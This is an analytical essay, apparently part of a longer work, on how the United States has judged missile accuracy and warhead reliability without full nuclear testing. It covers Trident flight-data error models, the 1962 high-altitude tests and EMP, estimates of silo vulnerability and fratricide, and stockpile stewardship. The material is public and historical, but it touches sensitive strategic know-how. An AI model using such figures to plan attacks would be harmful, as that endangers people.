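R describes the size of the measurement noise, ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and ⁻¹ denotes an inverse. The formula finds the set of errors that best fits the measurements, giving more weight to the more precise measurements. The matrix HᵀR⁻¹H is called the Fisher information, and its inverse shows how uncertain each estimate is.

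One flight reveals the errors of one missile. To learn about the whole force, the engineers combine many flights and estimate μ, the average of each underlying error, and Σ, which describes how the errors vary from missile to missile. The flights can follow different routes because each has its own H. An accelerometer has the same kind of error on a short flight as on a long one, even though the resulting miss is different.

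To predict accuracy on a new route, the engineers simulate the flight and calculate another sensitivity matrix, A, which turns the underlying errors into misses at the target. Then

predicted bias = Aμ

predicted scatter = AΣAᵀ

uncertainty of the predicted bias = APAᵀ

P is the uncertainty in the estimate of μ. For the invented missiles, the matrix A is [1 1] on the test range and [1 3] on the wartime route. Missile A's predicted scatter on the wartime route is 60² + 9 × 60² = 36,000 square metres, whose square root is the 190 m found earlier.

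*The Satellite Missile Tracking (SATRACK) System* (Simkins, 2018) lists predicting accuracy on untested routes among the Navy's original aims for the accuracy programme. The first combined analysis of Trident II used 19 flights. By 2005, the laboratory had processed more than 180 flights with SATRACK, about 100 of them by Trident II, according to *The Systems Analysis, Test, and Evaluation of Strategic Systems* (Levy, 2005).

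### A flight unlike the others

Early in the Trident II programme, after twelve flights over medium and long ranges, the engineers could predict accuracy well for similar routes and for ordinary short ones. The Navy then planned a short test flight on an unusually low trajectory, and the engineers found that the uncertainty in its expected accuracy was huge.

Payne and Feltquate trace this to two gyroscope errors that depend on acceleration. The twelve flights depended only on the sum of the two errors. On a short, low route, the missile could not shut down its motors early, so it had to steer indirectly to waste energy. This made the difference between the two errors matter. If engineers know only that two numbers add to 10, the numbers could be 5 and 5, or 50 and −40. More flights like the first twelve would have helped engineers estimate the sum more precisely, but not the difference.

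Before the missile flew, the engineers could tell from the calculated uncertainty that their prediction was poor. Payne and Feltquate say the engineers might otherwise have accepted the estimate as reasonable. Schlesinger and Garwin had treated every untried route as equally doubtful, but the Navy could now tell on which routes the existing flights supported a prediction, at least for the guidance system.

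The model also predicted a leftward bias for a group of medium-range flights and a rightward bias for a group of short-range flights, and the real impacts showed both. This is the best published evidence against Garwin's statement that nobody had calculated a bias beforehand, though the statement was probably fair when he made it in 1980. The evidence would be stronger if Payne and Feltquate had said whether they fitted the model without those flights, because a model fitted to a set of flights should reproduce their biases fairly well.

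The Air Force also tried SATRACK, on two MX flights around 1991, and found an error in the missile's starting conditions that its radars had missed. It still kept the radars because the programme was already meeting its accuracy goals. Thompson and colleagues, who report this, helped build SATRACK, and most of the detailed accounts of its success come from their laboratory.

### What the error model assumes

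The list of underlying errors has to be complete. If an error missing from the list affects the test flights, the engineers may attribute its effects to something else, and their predictions for other routes will be wrong. If the missing error appears only in war, the test measurements won't show it at all. The calculated uncertainty covers only the errors on the list.

The method also assumes that the missiles tested are typical of the rest and their errors follow a bell curve. Payne and Feltquate found that ten or twelve flights were enough for reasonable 90% confidence bounds, provided the new route was not dramatically different from those already flown. The Navy also has to keep testing because missiles age.

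As the number of flights fell in the 1990s, the Navy considered testing guidance systems on a centrifuge instead. It would take the systems from the fleet, spin them at up to ten times the force of gravity, and then return them. Because the direction of the force changes as the arm turns, a centrifuge can separate the two gyroscope errors that the twelve flights had not separated. But the Navy had always based its estimates of Trident II's accuracy on flights alone, because laboratory tests might not represent real flight.

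Payne and Feltquate proposed to check this statistically. If d is the difference between the centrifuge estimate and the flight estimate, and P₁ and P₂ are their uncertainties, the engineers calculate

X = dᵀ(P₁ + P₂)⁻¹d

A large X means the two kinds of test probably disagree. For a single error, the usual limit is 3.84. Suppose the estimates differ by 6 units, with a standard error of 2 for the centrifuge and 1 for the flights. X is then 36/(4 + 1) = 7.2, and the centrifuge fails the check. If there have been few flights and their standard error is 4, X is 36/(4 + 16) = 1.8, and the centrifuge passes. The Navy wanted the centrifuge because it had fewer flights, but fewer flights also make it harder to detect that a centrifuge is unrepresentative.

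Some of a missile's errors depend on where and when it flies. The Navy tests gyroscopes like those it would use in war, but it has to get data on gravity under the wartime route and weather over the target from other sources. During Trident tests, instruments record the re-entry and weather balloons measure the air. These measurements help engineers understand how a re-entry vehicle responds to wind, but planners would still need a forecast for the day of the attack.

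Modern simulations can model all these errors together. Arthur and Kemp (2025), in *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems*, simulate complete flights many times with random values for the uncertain quantities. They separate the errors due to gravity, the atmosphere and the instruments over a range of routes, for both ordinary and manoeuvrable re-entry vehicles. They also examine how much satellite navigation could improve on inertial guidance alone. The Cockburns discussed that possibility in 1980 and objected that an enemy could jam the signals.

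Engineers can simulate an Arctic route as easily as a Pacific one, but the simulation depends on what they already know about the instruments, gravity and the air. Levy wrote that simulations by themselves "provide no new information". They can show how a known error would affect a missile on a route that nobody has flown, but they cannot reveal an error that nobody has thought of. No flight test has measured how nuclear explosions near the silo or along the route would affect a missile's accuracy.

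## Missiles under nuclear attack

A test flight from California starts from an undamaged silo. In a war, a Minuteman might have had to sit in its silo while warheads exploded nearby, then launch and climb through the dust and radiation. The United States could study some of these effects directly until its last atmospheric tests in 1962. After that, it had to study most of them separately, using substitutes.

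### What a nearby explosion does

Engineers rate a silo by the overpressure it can withstand, which is how far the pressure of a blast wave exceeds normal air pressure. Bunn and Tsipis used the common estimate of 2,000 pounds per square inch for a Minuteman silo, about 136 times normal air pressure. Whether the silo fails depends mainly on the concrete door at the top. But the blast also pushes down on the surrounding soil and sends a shock through the ground. If this jolts the silo harder than the missile's shock absorbers can handle, the missile may break even if the silo survives.

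Radiation reaches a missile before the blast does. Gamma rays knock electrons loose inside electronic parts, and the resulting currents can scramble a computer's memory or burn out a circuit. Neutrons do slower, permanent damage by pushing atoms out of place in transistor crystals. Earth and concrete shield a missile in its silo from much of this radiation, but a missile in flight has little protection.

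An explosion above about 30 km also causes an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that lasts less than a millionth of a second. *United States High-Altitude Test Experiences* (Hoerlin, 1976) describes how this happens. Gamma rays from the bomb travel down to the air 20 to 40 km above the ground, where they knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off radio waves. Because the electrons move almost together, their waves add up, and the electric field at the ground can exceed 10,000 volts per metre over a large area. Cables and antennas pick up the pulse and carry it into equipment.

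Dust mainly endangers warheads on their way down. A half-megaton explosion low enough to destroy a silo sucks up thousands of tons of soil, in a wind strong enough to hold a two-ton boulder in the air. A missile leaving its silo moves slowly enough to pass through the cloud with comparatively little harm, but a warhead's re-entry vehicle hits the same particles at about 6 km per second.

In space, X-rays are a major threat to a re-entry vehicle. Near the ground the air absorbs them within a short distance, but in space they travel freely until they hit something. They heat the outermost layer of the heat shield so fast that it can vaporise, and the recoil drives a shock wave inwards. If a bomb gives off energy E as X-rays, each square centimetre facing it at a distance r receives

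F = E/(4πr²)

A megaton is 10¹⁵ calories. A bomb that released a megaton of X-rays would deliver about 124 calories per square centimetre at 8 km and about 15 at 23 km.

### Starfish Prime

On 8 July 1962 a Thor rocket carried a 1.4-megaton warhead from Johnston Island, south-west of Hawaii, to an altitude of 400 km, where it exploded. The test, Starfish Prime, was the first of five successful high-altitude explosions that year. According to the Defense Nuclear Agency, their purpose was to study nuclear explosions as defensive weapons against ballistic missiles. Planners also hoped Starfish Prime would show how an attacker might explode one warhead high above a target to disrupt the defender's radars long enough for other warheads to get through.

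Starfish Prime disrupted radar and communications appreciably less than expected, according to Narin and Dumas (1962), *A "Quick Look" at the Technical Results of Starfish Prime*, which compiled the data available in the field about ten days after the explosion. Censors deleted many of the figures before releasing the report, so how much less is not public. Two larger explosions at lower altitudes in 1958, Teak and Orange, had disrupted radio more severely.

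The most important experiment for re-entry vehicles largely failed. The Thor carried three 1,200-pound pods shaped like re-entry vehicles, with samples of material mounted on the back. The pods were supposed to separate and turn so that the samples faced the explosion.

- The nearest pod was in the right place, 8 km away, but faced the wrong way, so its samples recorded nothing about X-ray damage.
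- The second, 12 km away, was tilted by 43 degrees, and its own body shaded about half the measurements.
- The third was 23 km away instead of 14 km, where the X-rays were only about a third as intense as planned. It was tilted too, and produced no data on direct X-ray effects.

The explosion also filled part of the space around the Earth with fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped in a belt. Scientists had expected some trapping, because small explosions in 1958 had produced weak belts, but Hoerlin says nobody had expected a belt so intense or long-lasting. Four months later, a heavily shielded instrument in orbit measured 30 rads of radiation an hour, compared with 0.15 in almost the same place before the explosion. The British-American satellite Ariel began to fail within four days as its solar cells deteriorated. Transit 4B stopped transmitting on 2 August, and the research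 satellite Traac stopped about ten days later.

Scientists found the belt of trapped electrons hard to measure even after it had formed. In September 1962, researchers at Bell claimed that it had trapped more than half of the electrons from the bomb's radioactive debris. The true share was about 5%. Estimates of the total number of trapped electrons, based on data from different satellites, differed by a factor of about 200.

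Another test, Urraca, planned for an altitude of 1,300 km, was cancelled because of the damage. James Webb, the head of NASA, objected that more radiation could endanger the space programme. Hoerlin, a Los Alamos physicist, thought this an emotional response, since Urraca would have added less than 1% to the radiation belt. But Webb had just seen the experts badly underestimate the radiation from the previous test.

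### A pulse a thousand times too strong

The largest recorded error was in predicting the electromagnetic pulse. In 1957 the physicist Hans Bethe estimated the pulse from a high-altitude explosion by extrapolating from explosions lower in the atmosphere. Emanuelson's *EMP History* reports that his estimate was more than a thousand times too weak. Bethe's paper is still classified, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

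Scientists had already had a warning from Yucca, an April 1958 shot in which a balloon carried a 1.7-kiloton warhead to a height of about 26 km. Instruments on the island of Kusaie picked up a pulse that started in the opposite direction from the usual one and contained much higher frequencies. It was also horizontally polarised, although the theory predicted vertical polarisation. Scientists generally ignored the reading because it did not fit the theory.

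Not everyone relied on Bethe's theory. Mobility Engineering's *Nominal High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Waveforms* credits William Karzas and Richard Latter with estimating the new kind of signal before the 1962 tests. But the teams setting up the instruments still had no adequate theory, and Starfish Prime drove many of their instruments off the scale. The teams took more care with two later shots, Bluegill and Kingfish. In 1963 Conrad Longmire of Los Alamos saw the recordings from those shots and worked out the mechanism that physicists accept today. Many of his colleagues agreed only after doing the calculations their own way. Longmire (1986) was still answering doubters in *Justification and Verification of High-Altitude EMP Theory*.

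Emanuelson estimates that the pulse's electric field was 5,600 volts per metre in Hawaii, about 1,400 km from the explosion. The pulse put out about 300 streetlights, between 1% and 3% of the total, and damaged a telephone company's microwave link. Vittitoe, in *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, concluded that the pulse caused the streetlight failures. Vittitoe also complained that predictions of the pulse's effects ranged from severe destruction to no damage, with little convincing analysis for either extreme.

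Later calculations showed that the same explosion over the northern United States would have produced a field of 22,000 to 30,000 volts per metre, four or five times as strong as in Hawaii, because the Earth's magnetic field is stronger there and lies at a different angle. The test could show that the theory was wrong, but its measurements in the Pacific were a poor guide to the field that would reach a silo in Montana.

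The nearest thing to evidence about missiles came from the many small rockets that carried instruments during the tests. Hoerlin reports no failures in their telemetry, the radio equipment that sent back data. Narin and Dumas, however, list several rocket experiments that lost data to telemetry failures, without explaining the failures. Hoerlin may have counted only failures traced to the pulse.

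### The Senate debate of 1963

A year after Starfish Prime, the Senate considered whether to approve the treaty that banned such tests. Military witnesses said the United States could not verify that its silos would survive an attack, or that a missile defence would work, without atmospheric explosions. General Power's demand for a live firing of a missile was part of the same argument against the treaty. A Senate subcommittee on military preparedness, chaired by John Stennis, largely accepted these objections.

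Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, agreed that some uncertainty would remain but denied that it was dangerous. He argued that underground tests could answer many of the questions, and that the country could make up for the rest by building more missiles and dispersing them, so that an enemy would have to attack each silo separately. He added that many of the hardest problems in missile defense, such as telling warheads from decoys, had nothing to do with nuclear tests.

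The administration won the vote by 80 to 19 on 24 September 1963. It had needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who set four conditions: an extensive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing quickly, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. President Kennedy promised all four.

McNamara's argument works well for blast. If each of 1,000 silos has an even chance of surviving, independently of the others, about 500 will survive, and building more silos can offset an error in the estimate. The argument works badly for a weakness that all the missiles share. If there is an even chance that the pulse disables every Minuteman, adding another thousand missiles of the same design does not change that chance. Dispersal does not help much either. An explosion 400 km up is above the horizon for everything within about 2,200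 km, so a single one over Nebraska would have been in the line of sight of every Minuteman field.

The opponents' argument also had a gap, because atmospheric tests had been legal until 1963 and had still left the silos unproven. Bunn and Tsipis found that no test had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion. The hardest targets of interest in the early 1960s were only about a tenth as strong as later silos, so there was little nuclear data above 200 pounds per square inch and even less above 500. The few measurements at higher pressures were widely scattered and often disagreed with theory. More tests might have helped, but only if the government had been willing to explode large weapons near the ground and accept the fallout.

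### One effect at a time

After 1963 engineers used four main substitutes.

| Substitute | What it reproduces | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear test | X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons striking a component | Blast in open air, dust, the pulse created in the upper atmosphere, the heat of re-entry |
| Large conventional explosion | Blast and ground shock on a model silo | Radiation and the pulse |
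| Pulse simulator | The electric field around a missile or aircraft | Radiation striking the circuits at the same time, and earlier damage from shock |
| Computer code | Any combination that the programmers can describe in equations | Effects that nobody has thought of |

For an underground radiation test, engineers placed the nuclear device at one end of a long pipe and the samples further along, and pumped out the air so that X-rays could travel as they do in space. Fast-closing doors sealed the pipe before the debris arrived. In one respect this was better than Starfish Prime, because the samples stayed in place and faced the device. McNamara was right to expect a lot from such tests, but they did not reproduce the conditions of reentry, when a part is falling through the atmosphere with a hot, partly worn heat shield.

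Conventional explosions can reproduce nuclear blast on a smaller scale. In 1985 the government set off about 4,700 tons of explosive in New Mexico in a test called Minor Scale. Blast distances and durations grow with the cube root of the energy. An explosion 125 times weaker than a 550-kiloton warhead, or about 4.4 kilotons, therefore produces the same pressure at a fifth of the distance, for a fifth of the time. Engineers can use such an explosion to test a silo built at one-fifth scale. But they can't scale down gravity or the layers of soil and rock at the real site, so they still have to calculate how a full-size silo would move. Bunn and Tsipis thought the strength of a silo was uncertain by at least 20%.

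The best-known pulse simulator was the Trestle, at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. Its builders used wood and glue and almost no metal, because metal could distort the electric field. The platform was high enough to imitate flight and strong enough to hold a B-52 bomber. Generators on either side sent a pulse across the aircraft. Other simulators at the base tested missiles.

A simulator produces only the pulse its designers specify. If the Air Force had built one in 1958 using Bethe's theory, its missiles could have passed a test a thousand times too weak. Designers knew what to specify largely because instruments had recorded a real pulse in 1962. Computer models also depend on measurements of real explosions. The American Physical Society reports that thousands of scientists spent decades developing models of high-altitude explosions, and that the magnetic tapes from Starfish Prime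 are among the few recordings of a real one.

Failures that need two causes are the hardest to find when each effect is tested separately. Suppose a blast bends a silo's door slightly, leaving a gap in the metal that keeps out the electromagnetic pulse, and a second warhead then explodes high overhead. The missile fails, even though the door passed the blast test because it stayed in place and the electronics passed the simulator test because the door was undamaged. A computer code could predict this failure, but only if someone had thought to include the gap.

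### Fratricide

In an attack on Minuteman silos, Soviet planners would have aimed at least two warheads at each silo to make up for misses and failures. The explosion of the first warhead could have disabled the second, an effect strategists call fratricide.

If two warheads reach the same target together, radiation from the first to explode destroys the other. Bunn and Tsipis put the lethal radius at about 800 m for a 550-kiloton explosion. If the second warhead arrives a few seconds later, it meets the fireball, violent winds and flying debris. A particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy it. Particles that size can take up to 20 minutes to fall. Finer dust stays up longer, and it wears away the nose of a re-entry vehicle and pushes it off course.

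Even a test with two live warheads would not have shown the whole effect, because only an attack with hundreds of warheads would create the same dust conditions. Ten minutes after an explosion, its cloud covers about 100 square kilometres and is about 8 km thick. Minuteman silos stood about 8 km apart, or one to roughly 64 square kilometres, so the clouds would merge in an attack on a whole field. A warhead aimed at one silo would then have to fly through dust from explosions over others.

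Bunn and Tsipis could offer only what they called order-of-magnitude estimates. They assumed that the second wave came ten minutes after the first, that the cloud destroyed 5% of the second wave's warheads, and that it doubled the part of their aiming error that arose during re-entry. Under these assumptions, the cloud reduced the share of silos destroyed from 72% to 65%.

The delay creates a further problem, because surviving missiles could launch before the second wave arrives. The effect is easy to reconstruct from their figures. A Soviet warhead had a 75% chance of working and, if it worked, a 63% chance of destroying the silo, so the first wave destroys about 47% of the silos. Fratricide reduces each second warhead's chance from 47% to about 34%:

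0.47 + 0.53 × 0.34 ≈ 0.65

Now suppose that wherever the first warhead failed to work, the American missile escapes. That removes 25% of the silos from the second wave's reach and leaves 28%:

0.47 + 0.28 × 0.34 ≈ 0.56 or 0.57

Bunn and Tsipis give 56%. An attacker might prevent the escape by exploding extra warheads over the field at intervals, a tactic known as pindown, but that would use up more weapons. A third wave was not attractive either. In their worst case, where accuracy, reliability, explosive power and silo strength all turned out badly for the attacker, it raised the share destroyed only from 45% to 57%, even if no missiles escaped. The Soviet Union would have used 1,000 more warheads to destroy about 250 American ones.

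All of these results depend on the guesses of 5% and a doubled error, which Bunn and Tsipis considered cautious but could not check. When faced with such uncertainty, American officials often assumed the worst. Hafemeister (1997), in *Reflections on the GAO Report on the Nuclear Triad*, describes a later review in which congressional auditors found that the government had overstated the danger to its silos by using the highest estimates of Soviet missile performance and discounting uncertainties that "could not have been resolved short of nuclear conflict". Caspar Weinberger, who had been defense secretary for most of the 1980s, defended the practice by arguing that the country could not risk being wrong.

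A Soviet planner who assumed the worst would have expected the attack to go badly. Fratricide could therefore help to deter an attack even though no one knew how strong the effect was. Relying on it to protect missiles was much riskier. In November 1982 President Reagan proposed doing so with Dense Pack, a plan to put 100 MX missiles in silos only about 550 m apart so that incoming warheads would destroy one another. Critics answered that the Soviet Union might time its explosions to avoid the effect, and neither they nor the plan's supporters could test their claims. Three of the five Joint Chiefs opposed the plan, and in December Congress refused to pay for it.

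## Certifying warheads without explosive tests since 1992

After 1963, engineers used underground explosions to learn much of what they could no longer learn from atmospheric tests. The United States stopped these underground tests too in September 1992. Its warheads have since aged more than thirty years, and workers have rebuilt many of them with new parts. According to the Congressional Research Service, stockpile stewardship, the programme that replaced explosive tests, began in 1993.

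Each year the directors of three laboratories must tell the secretary of energy in writing whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective. They must also say whether explosive tests need to resume in the following year to keep it that way, according to the National Academies. Los Alamos and Livermore are responsible for the nuclear parts of the warheads, and Sandia for most of the rest.

### What the directors have to go on

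Much of the evidence comes from taking warheads apart. Traditionally, technicians withdrew about eleven of each type a year and searched them for corrosion, cracks and other damage. In two years they would examine 22, which gives a 90% chance of finding at least one bad warhead if 10% are bad, but only a 20% chance if 1% are. Inspection is therefore best at finding common mechanical faults, such as the W47's jammed safing device.

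Technicians rebuild some of the dismantled warheads as flight-test copies, with sensors and inert material in place of the nuclear parts. The military flies the copies on missiles or drops them from aircraft, and the sensors record whether the arming and firing signals arrive on time.

It is harder to find out whether the nuclear parts would then explode. Conventional explosive starts the nuclear reaction by crushing the pit, a plutonium shell at the centre of the warhead's primary. The laboratories crush full-size copies of the pit, made of a metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction, and X-ray them as they collapse. They also carry out subcritical experiments in tunnels under the Nevada desert, using real plutonium in an amount or arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Scorpius, a new X-ray machine in Nevada, should eventually let scientists photograph plutonium in the last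 stages of an implosion.

Livermore studies fusion at its National Ignition Facility, where 192 laser beams crush a small capsule of hydrogen fuel. On 5 December 2022, a capsule released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, more than the 2.05 megajoules the lasers had delivered. Livermore had expected success by 2012 based on its simulations, but the capsules fired by then produced far less energy than predicted. Capsules differ from warheads, and the scientists had no archive of successful laser shots against which to check their codes. Still, the 2012 prediction was one of the few times since 1992 that weapon scientists publicly predicted a fusion yield and then tested the prediction.

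Scientists put all these results into computer codes that simulate a warhead's explosion, and check the codes against the country's 1,054 explosive tests. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* gives 1,030, which excludes 24 joint tests with Britain. It also quotes Brandon Williams, who now heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), telling senators in 2025 that "we collected more data than anyone else".

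### Margins and uncertainties

In 2001 the laboratories began using a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties to judge from this evidence whether a warhead would work. They list the points, called gates, at which an explosion could fail to progress. At one gate, the primary must release enough energy to set off the secondary, the stage that produces most of a warhead's yield.

For each gate, scientists estimate the threshold the warhead has to reach and the value it would reach. The margin, M, is the difference between the two. The uncertainty, U, is the sum of how far each estimate could be wrong in the unfavourable direction.

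Suppose that the threshold is 100, in arbitrary units, and the predicted value is 130. The prediction could be 7 too high and the threshold could be 5 too low, so U is 12:

M/U = (130 − 100)/12 = 30/12 = 2.5

In the worst case the warhead would reach 123 and need 105, leaving 18 to spare. If M/U were exactly 1, the warhead would only just reach the threshold in the worst case. The laboratories want a ratio well above 1 because they may have underestimated U.

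How reassuring a ratio of 2.5 is depends on what the scientists mean by uncertainty. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance of failure at this gate is about one in 160 if the 12 units are one standard deviation, and about one in 3.5 million if they are two. In 2009, a National Academies committee reported that the laboratories had no common definition of uncertainty. The Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) had already found that they were applying the method unevenly.

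The committee nevertheless called the method a "sound and valuable framework". The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* explains that the method requires the laboratories to state their uncertainties as well as their margins, and helps them decide which experiments to fund. Recalculating the ratio of margin to uncertainty as a part deteriorates can also help them decide when to replace it. But the committee warned that a few ratios could not convey everything a proper assessment needs, and that the method would still depend on expert judgement.

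It gave an example of two different stockpiles that could both be labelled "90%". In the first, variation in manufacture means that nine warheads in ten will work, so aiming two at a target raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. In the second, the warheads are all alike, and scientists are 90% sure of the physics on which they all depend. Aiming a second warhead then does not improve the odds, as with any weakness that all the missiles share.

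### Failures that are not on the list

Like the Navy's error model for Trident, the method covers only what someone has thought to list. The following example is a hypothetical warhead with four gates, one of which its designers have overlooked.

| Gate | Threshold | Predicted value | U | M/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 130 | 12 | 2.5 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 10 | 3.0 |
| C | 20 | 40 | 5 | 4.0 |
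| D, overlooked | 60 | 63 | 6 | 0.5 |

The designers would report that the weakest gate has a ratio of 2.5. If they spent ten years halving the uncertainty at gates A, B and C, they would report a ratio of 5, but the warhead would be no more likely to work at gate D.

The committee found that the laboratories' list of gates was incomplete, and that they had not finished applying the method to the gates already on it. The method may miss mechanical faults altogether. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, a Livermore paper, describes the laboratory's version as mainly a physics assessment of nuclear performance. The W47 could have scored well on such an assessment while its safing device was jamming, so the laboratories still have to take warheads apart to check for such faults.

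The codes contain four adjustable settings, which the committee called knobs, for processes that scientists did not understand in detail. The committee considered the knobs together to be the largest gap in scientific understanding of the nuclear explosive process. Users set the knobs so that the codes reproduce past explosive tests. A code's errors can cancel out when it reproduces an old test, as a missile's can on the test range, and then lead to wrong predictions for a warhead that has aged or changed.

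There was also no clear way to tell how close a new case was to the old tests. The committee found that engineers could use the Navy's error model to tell when a trajectory was too unfamiliar, but users of the weapon codes had to rely heavily on their own judgement.

### Plutonium older than any that was tested

As every warhead ages, it becomes less like the ones that were tested. The United States has made few pits since the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado closed in 1989. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2024) reports that most pits are at least 30 years old, and that those in the stockpile are older than the pits used in underground tests were when tested.

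When a plutonium atom decays, it throws out a helium nucleus and recoils, which knocks other atoms out of place. Most of these atoms settle back, but the helium gathers in tiny bubbles, and americium, uranium and neptunium build up in the metal. Scientists worry that these changes could affect how a pit compresses, and so reduce the yield of the primary until it no longer sets off the secondary.

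In 2006 the laboratories estimated that most pits would last at least 85 years, according to a news report quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006). JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the government, reviewed their work. In *Pit Lifetime*, the public version of the review, Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007) concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. For the others, the laboratories had proposed remedies or were already applying them.

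The evidence included old explosive tests of pits of various ages. Some of these tests had measured important quantities to within 1% to 3%, and they showed no sign of harmful ageing. To look further ahead, the laboratories added plutonium-238, which decays about 275 times as fast as the main isotope, to samples of pit metal. By 2024, these samples could imitate the effects of 150 years or more of ageing, while naturally aged samples were at most 65 years old. The method is weakened by the speed at which damage builds up, which gives the metal less time to repair itself than it would have in a real pit. The laboratories tried to correct for this by keeping samples at different temperatures, and Hemley and colleagues found the artificially and naturally aged samples broadly similar.

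The reviewers defined a pit's lifetime as the age at which the margin has shrunk to the size of the uncertainty. In simplified form, suppose that the margin starts at M₀ and falls by S a year, while the uncertainty starts at U₀ and grows by δS a year, because scientists do not know S exactly. The lifetime T is then

T = (M₀ − U₀)/(S + δS)

Suppose the earlier warhead, with a margin of 30 and an uncertainty of 12, loses 0.1 of its margin each year. If scientists know that rate exactly, its lifetime is 180 years. If their estimate could be off by 0.1 a year, its lifetime is 90 years. Better measurements can therefore add decades to a pit's official lifetime without any change in the metal. At the less certain rate, a warhead with an initial margin of only 15 would have a lifetime of 15 years, mainly because it had so little to spare when new. Hemley and colleagues said that the main problem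 with the real low-margin warheads was likewise their initial margins and uncertainties.

JASON was less comfortable in November 2019. In a short letter, which NNSA (2020) passed on to the Senate, it saw no impending problem but said the laboratories had not given ageing research enough priority over the previous decade. It also said the codes might be "out of their domain of validity" when used to assess aged pits. It urged the government to start making pits again as quickly as possible, because even in the best case the stockpile would eventually include some that were eighty years old.

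Congress then ordered a ten-year research plan, which NNSA produced in 2021, with an estimated cost of $1 billion. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reports on the first five years. Tests before 2010 had shown no loss in the properties that matter to a weapon, but later ones began to show some effects of age in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. JASON concluded that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the changes did not give reason to doubt present performance. It expects new estimates of margin and uncertainty for each type of weapon by fiscal year 2030. But the new equipment for subcritical experiments is late, and JASON wants experiments with it to begin by fiscal year 2035.

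The reassuring 2006 assessment of plutonium pits has held up for twenty years, but it has been checked only with laboratory measurements and simulations, without exploding an old pit. NNSA published only the summary of the 2026 study, which gives no lifetime in years, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 100-year minimum still holds.

JASON is more credible because its finding was inconvenient for NNSA. Liang (2026) points out in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that slow ageing may complicate the agency's case for large-scale pit production. NNSA is supposed to reach 80 pits a year, 50 of them at a South Carolina plant that it has provisionally budgeted at $25 billion and does not expect to finish before late 2031. JASON still supports having the capacity as insurance.

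New pits would remove the doubt about age, but they might have manufacturing flaws. Los Alamos made 31 pits for the W88, a Trident warhead, between 2007 and 2011, and had to certify pits from a new production line without a nuclear test. Other parts of a warhead age too. In 2006 NNSA cited aging in the conventional explosive and other organic materials, as well as corrosion of uranium and plutonium.

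### Whether the skill is fading

All these methods need people who can tell when a calculation is wrong. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of this ability is tacit, meaning that designers learn it from experience and from one another and cannot fully write it down. If design and testing stopped for long enough, the last people with the skill would retire without passing it on. The documents would survive, but a later generation would have to reinvent part of the craft.

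MacKenzie and Spinardi summarised the argument in The Independent, recalling how badly physicists had at first underestimated how hard it would be to design a bomb. During the Second World War, Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

*A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005), by Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had done fieldwork at Livermore, compares three generations of weapon scientists. Those who arrived after 1992 have learned from simulations and older colleagues, and have never tested their own predictions with a nuclear explosion. A designer who was 30 at the last US test is now 64.

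In *Repairing Credibility* (2012), Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke examined why people still trusted the weapons. They described stewardship as a repair. The laboratories had lost the explosive tests that had partly supported their credibility, and they rebuilt it around computing and experiments. If they are right, the confidence of politicians and generals shows that the repair succeeded, but that confidence is not separate evidence that the warheads work.

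The best-known loss of skill was in manufacturing Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76, another Trident warhead. When workers had to make Fogbank again in the 2000s to refurbish the warhead, the United States had not produced it for years. They followed the old process, but the product came out wrong. Los Alamos later reported that modern purification was removing an essential impurity found in the original raw material. The original workers had never known that the impurity mattered. The problem delayed the refurbishment by about a year.

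The Fogbank case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi, since the written instructions were not enough to reproduce the material. It also supports the laboratories, whose scientists found the cause of the problem and ended up knowing more than the people who first made the material. But the scientists knew they had a problem because they could test the product. If a designer misjudged how a change would affect a nuclear explosion, the mistake could stay hidden for as long as the moratorium lasts.

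The laboratories usually reply that they understand warheads better now than when they tested them. Ernest Moniz, a physicist who was then energy secretary, attributed this view to the laboratory directors in 2015. The claim is plausible because, when warheads were tested, a designer could adjust a device until it worked without knowing exactly why, whereas stewardship has funded decades of research into the reasons. In 2024 the head of NNSA said there were "no technical reasons" to test.

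Scientists could well understand an old, tested design better than its designers did and still be worse at judging how far they can safely depart from it. The risk is therefore greatest when the laboratories change a design. In its 2019 letter, JASON advised care with modifications, such as a different explosive, that might move a warhead away from tested designs. A change of explosive had made the W52 a dud. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts also worry the warheads now in development will lead to demands for explosive tests.

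No public evidence shows that weapon designers' judgement has declined as quickly as Livermore forecast in 1987, but explosive tests, which could have shown such a decline most directly, ended in 1992.

### The order of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, President Trump announced an order to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) noted that officials had certified the stockpile only weeks earlier. In April 2025, Williams had told the Senate that he would not recommend explosive tests, though he added that the decision would be made above his level.

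Three days after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests under discussion were "system tests" and "non-critical explosions". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* reports that Wright ruled out nuclear explosions only for the time being.

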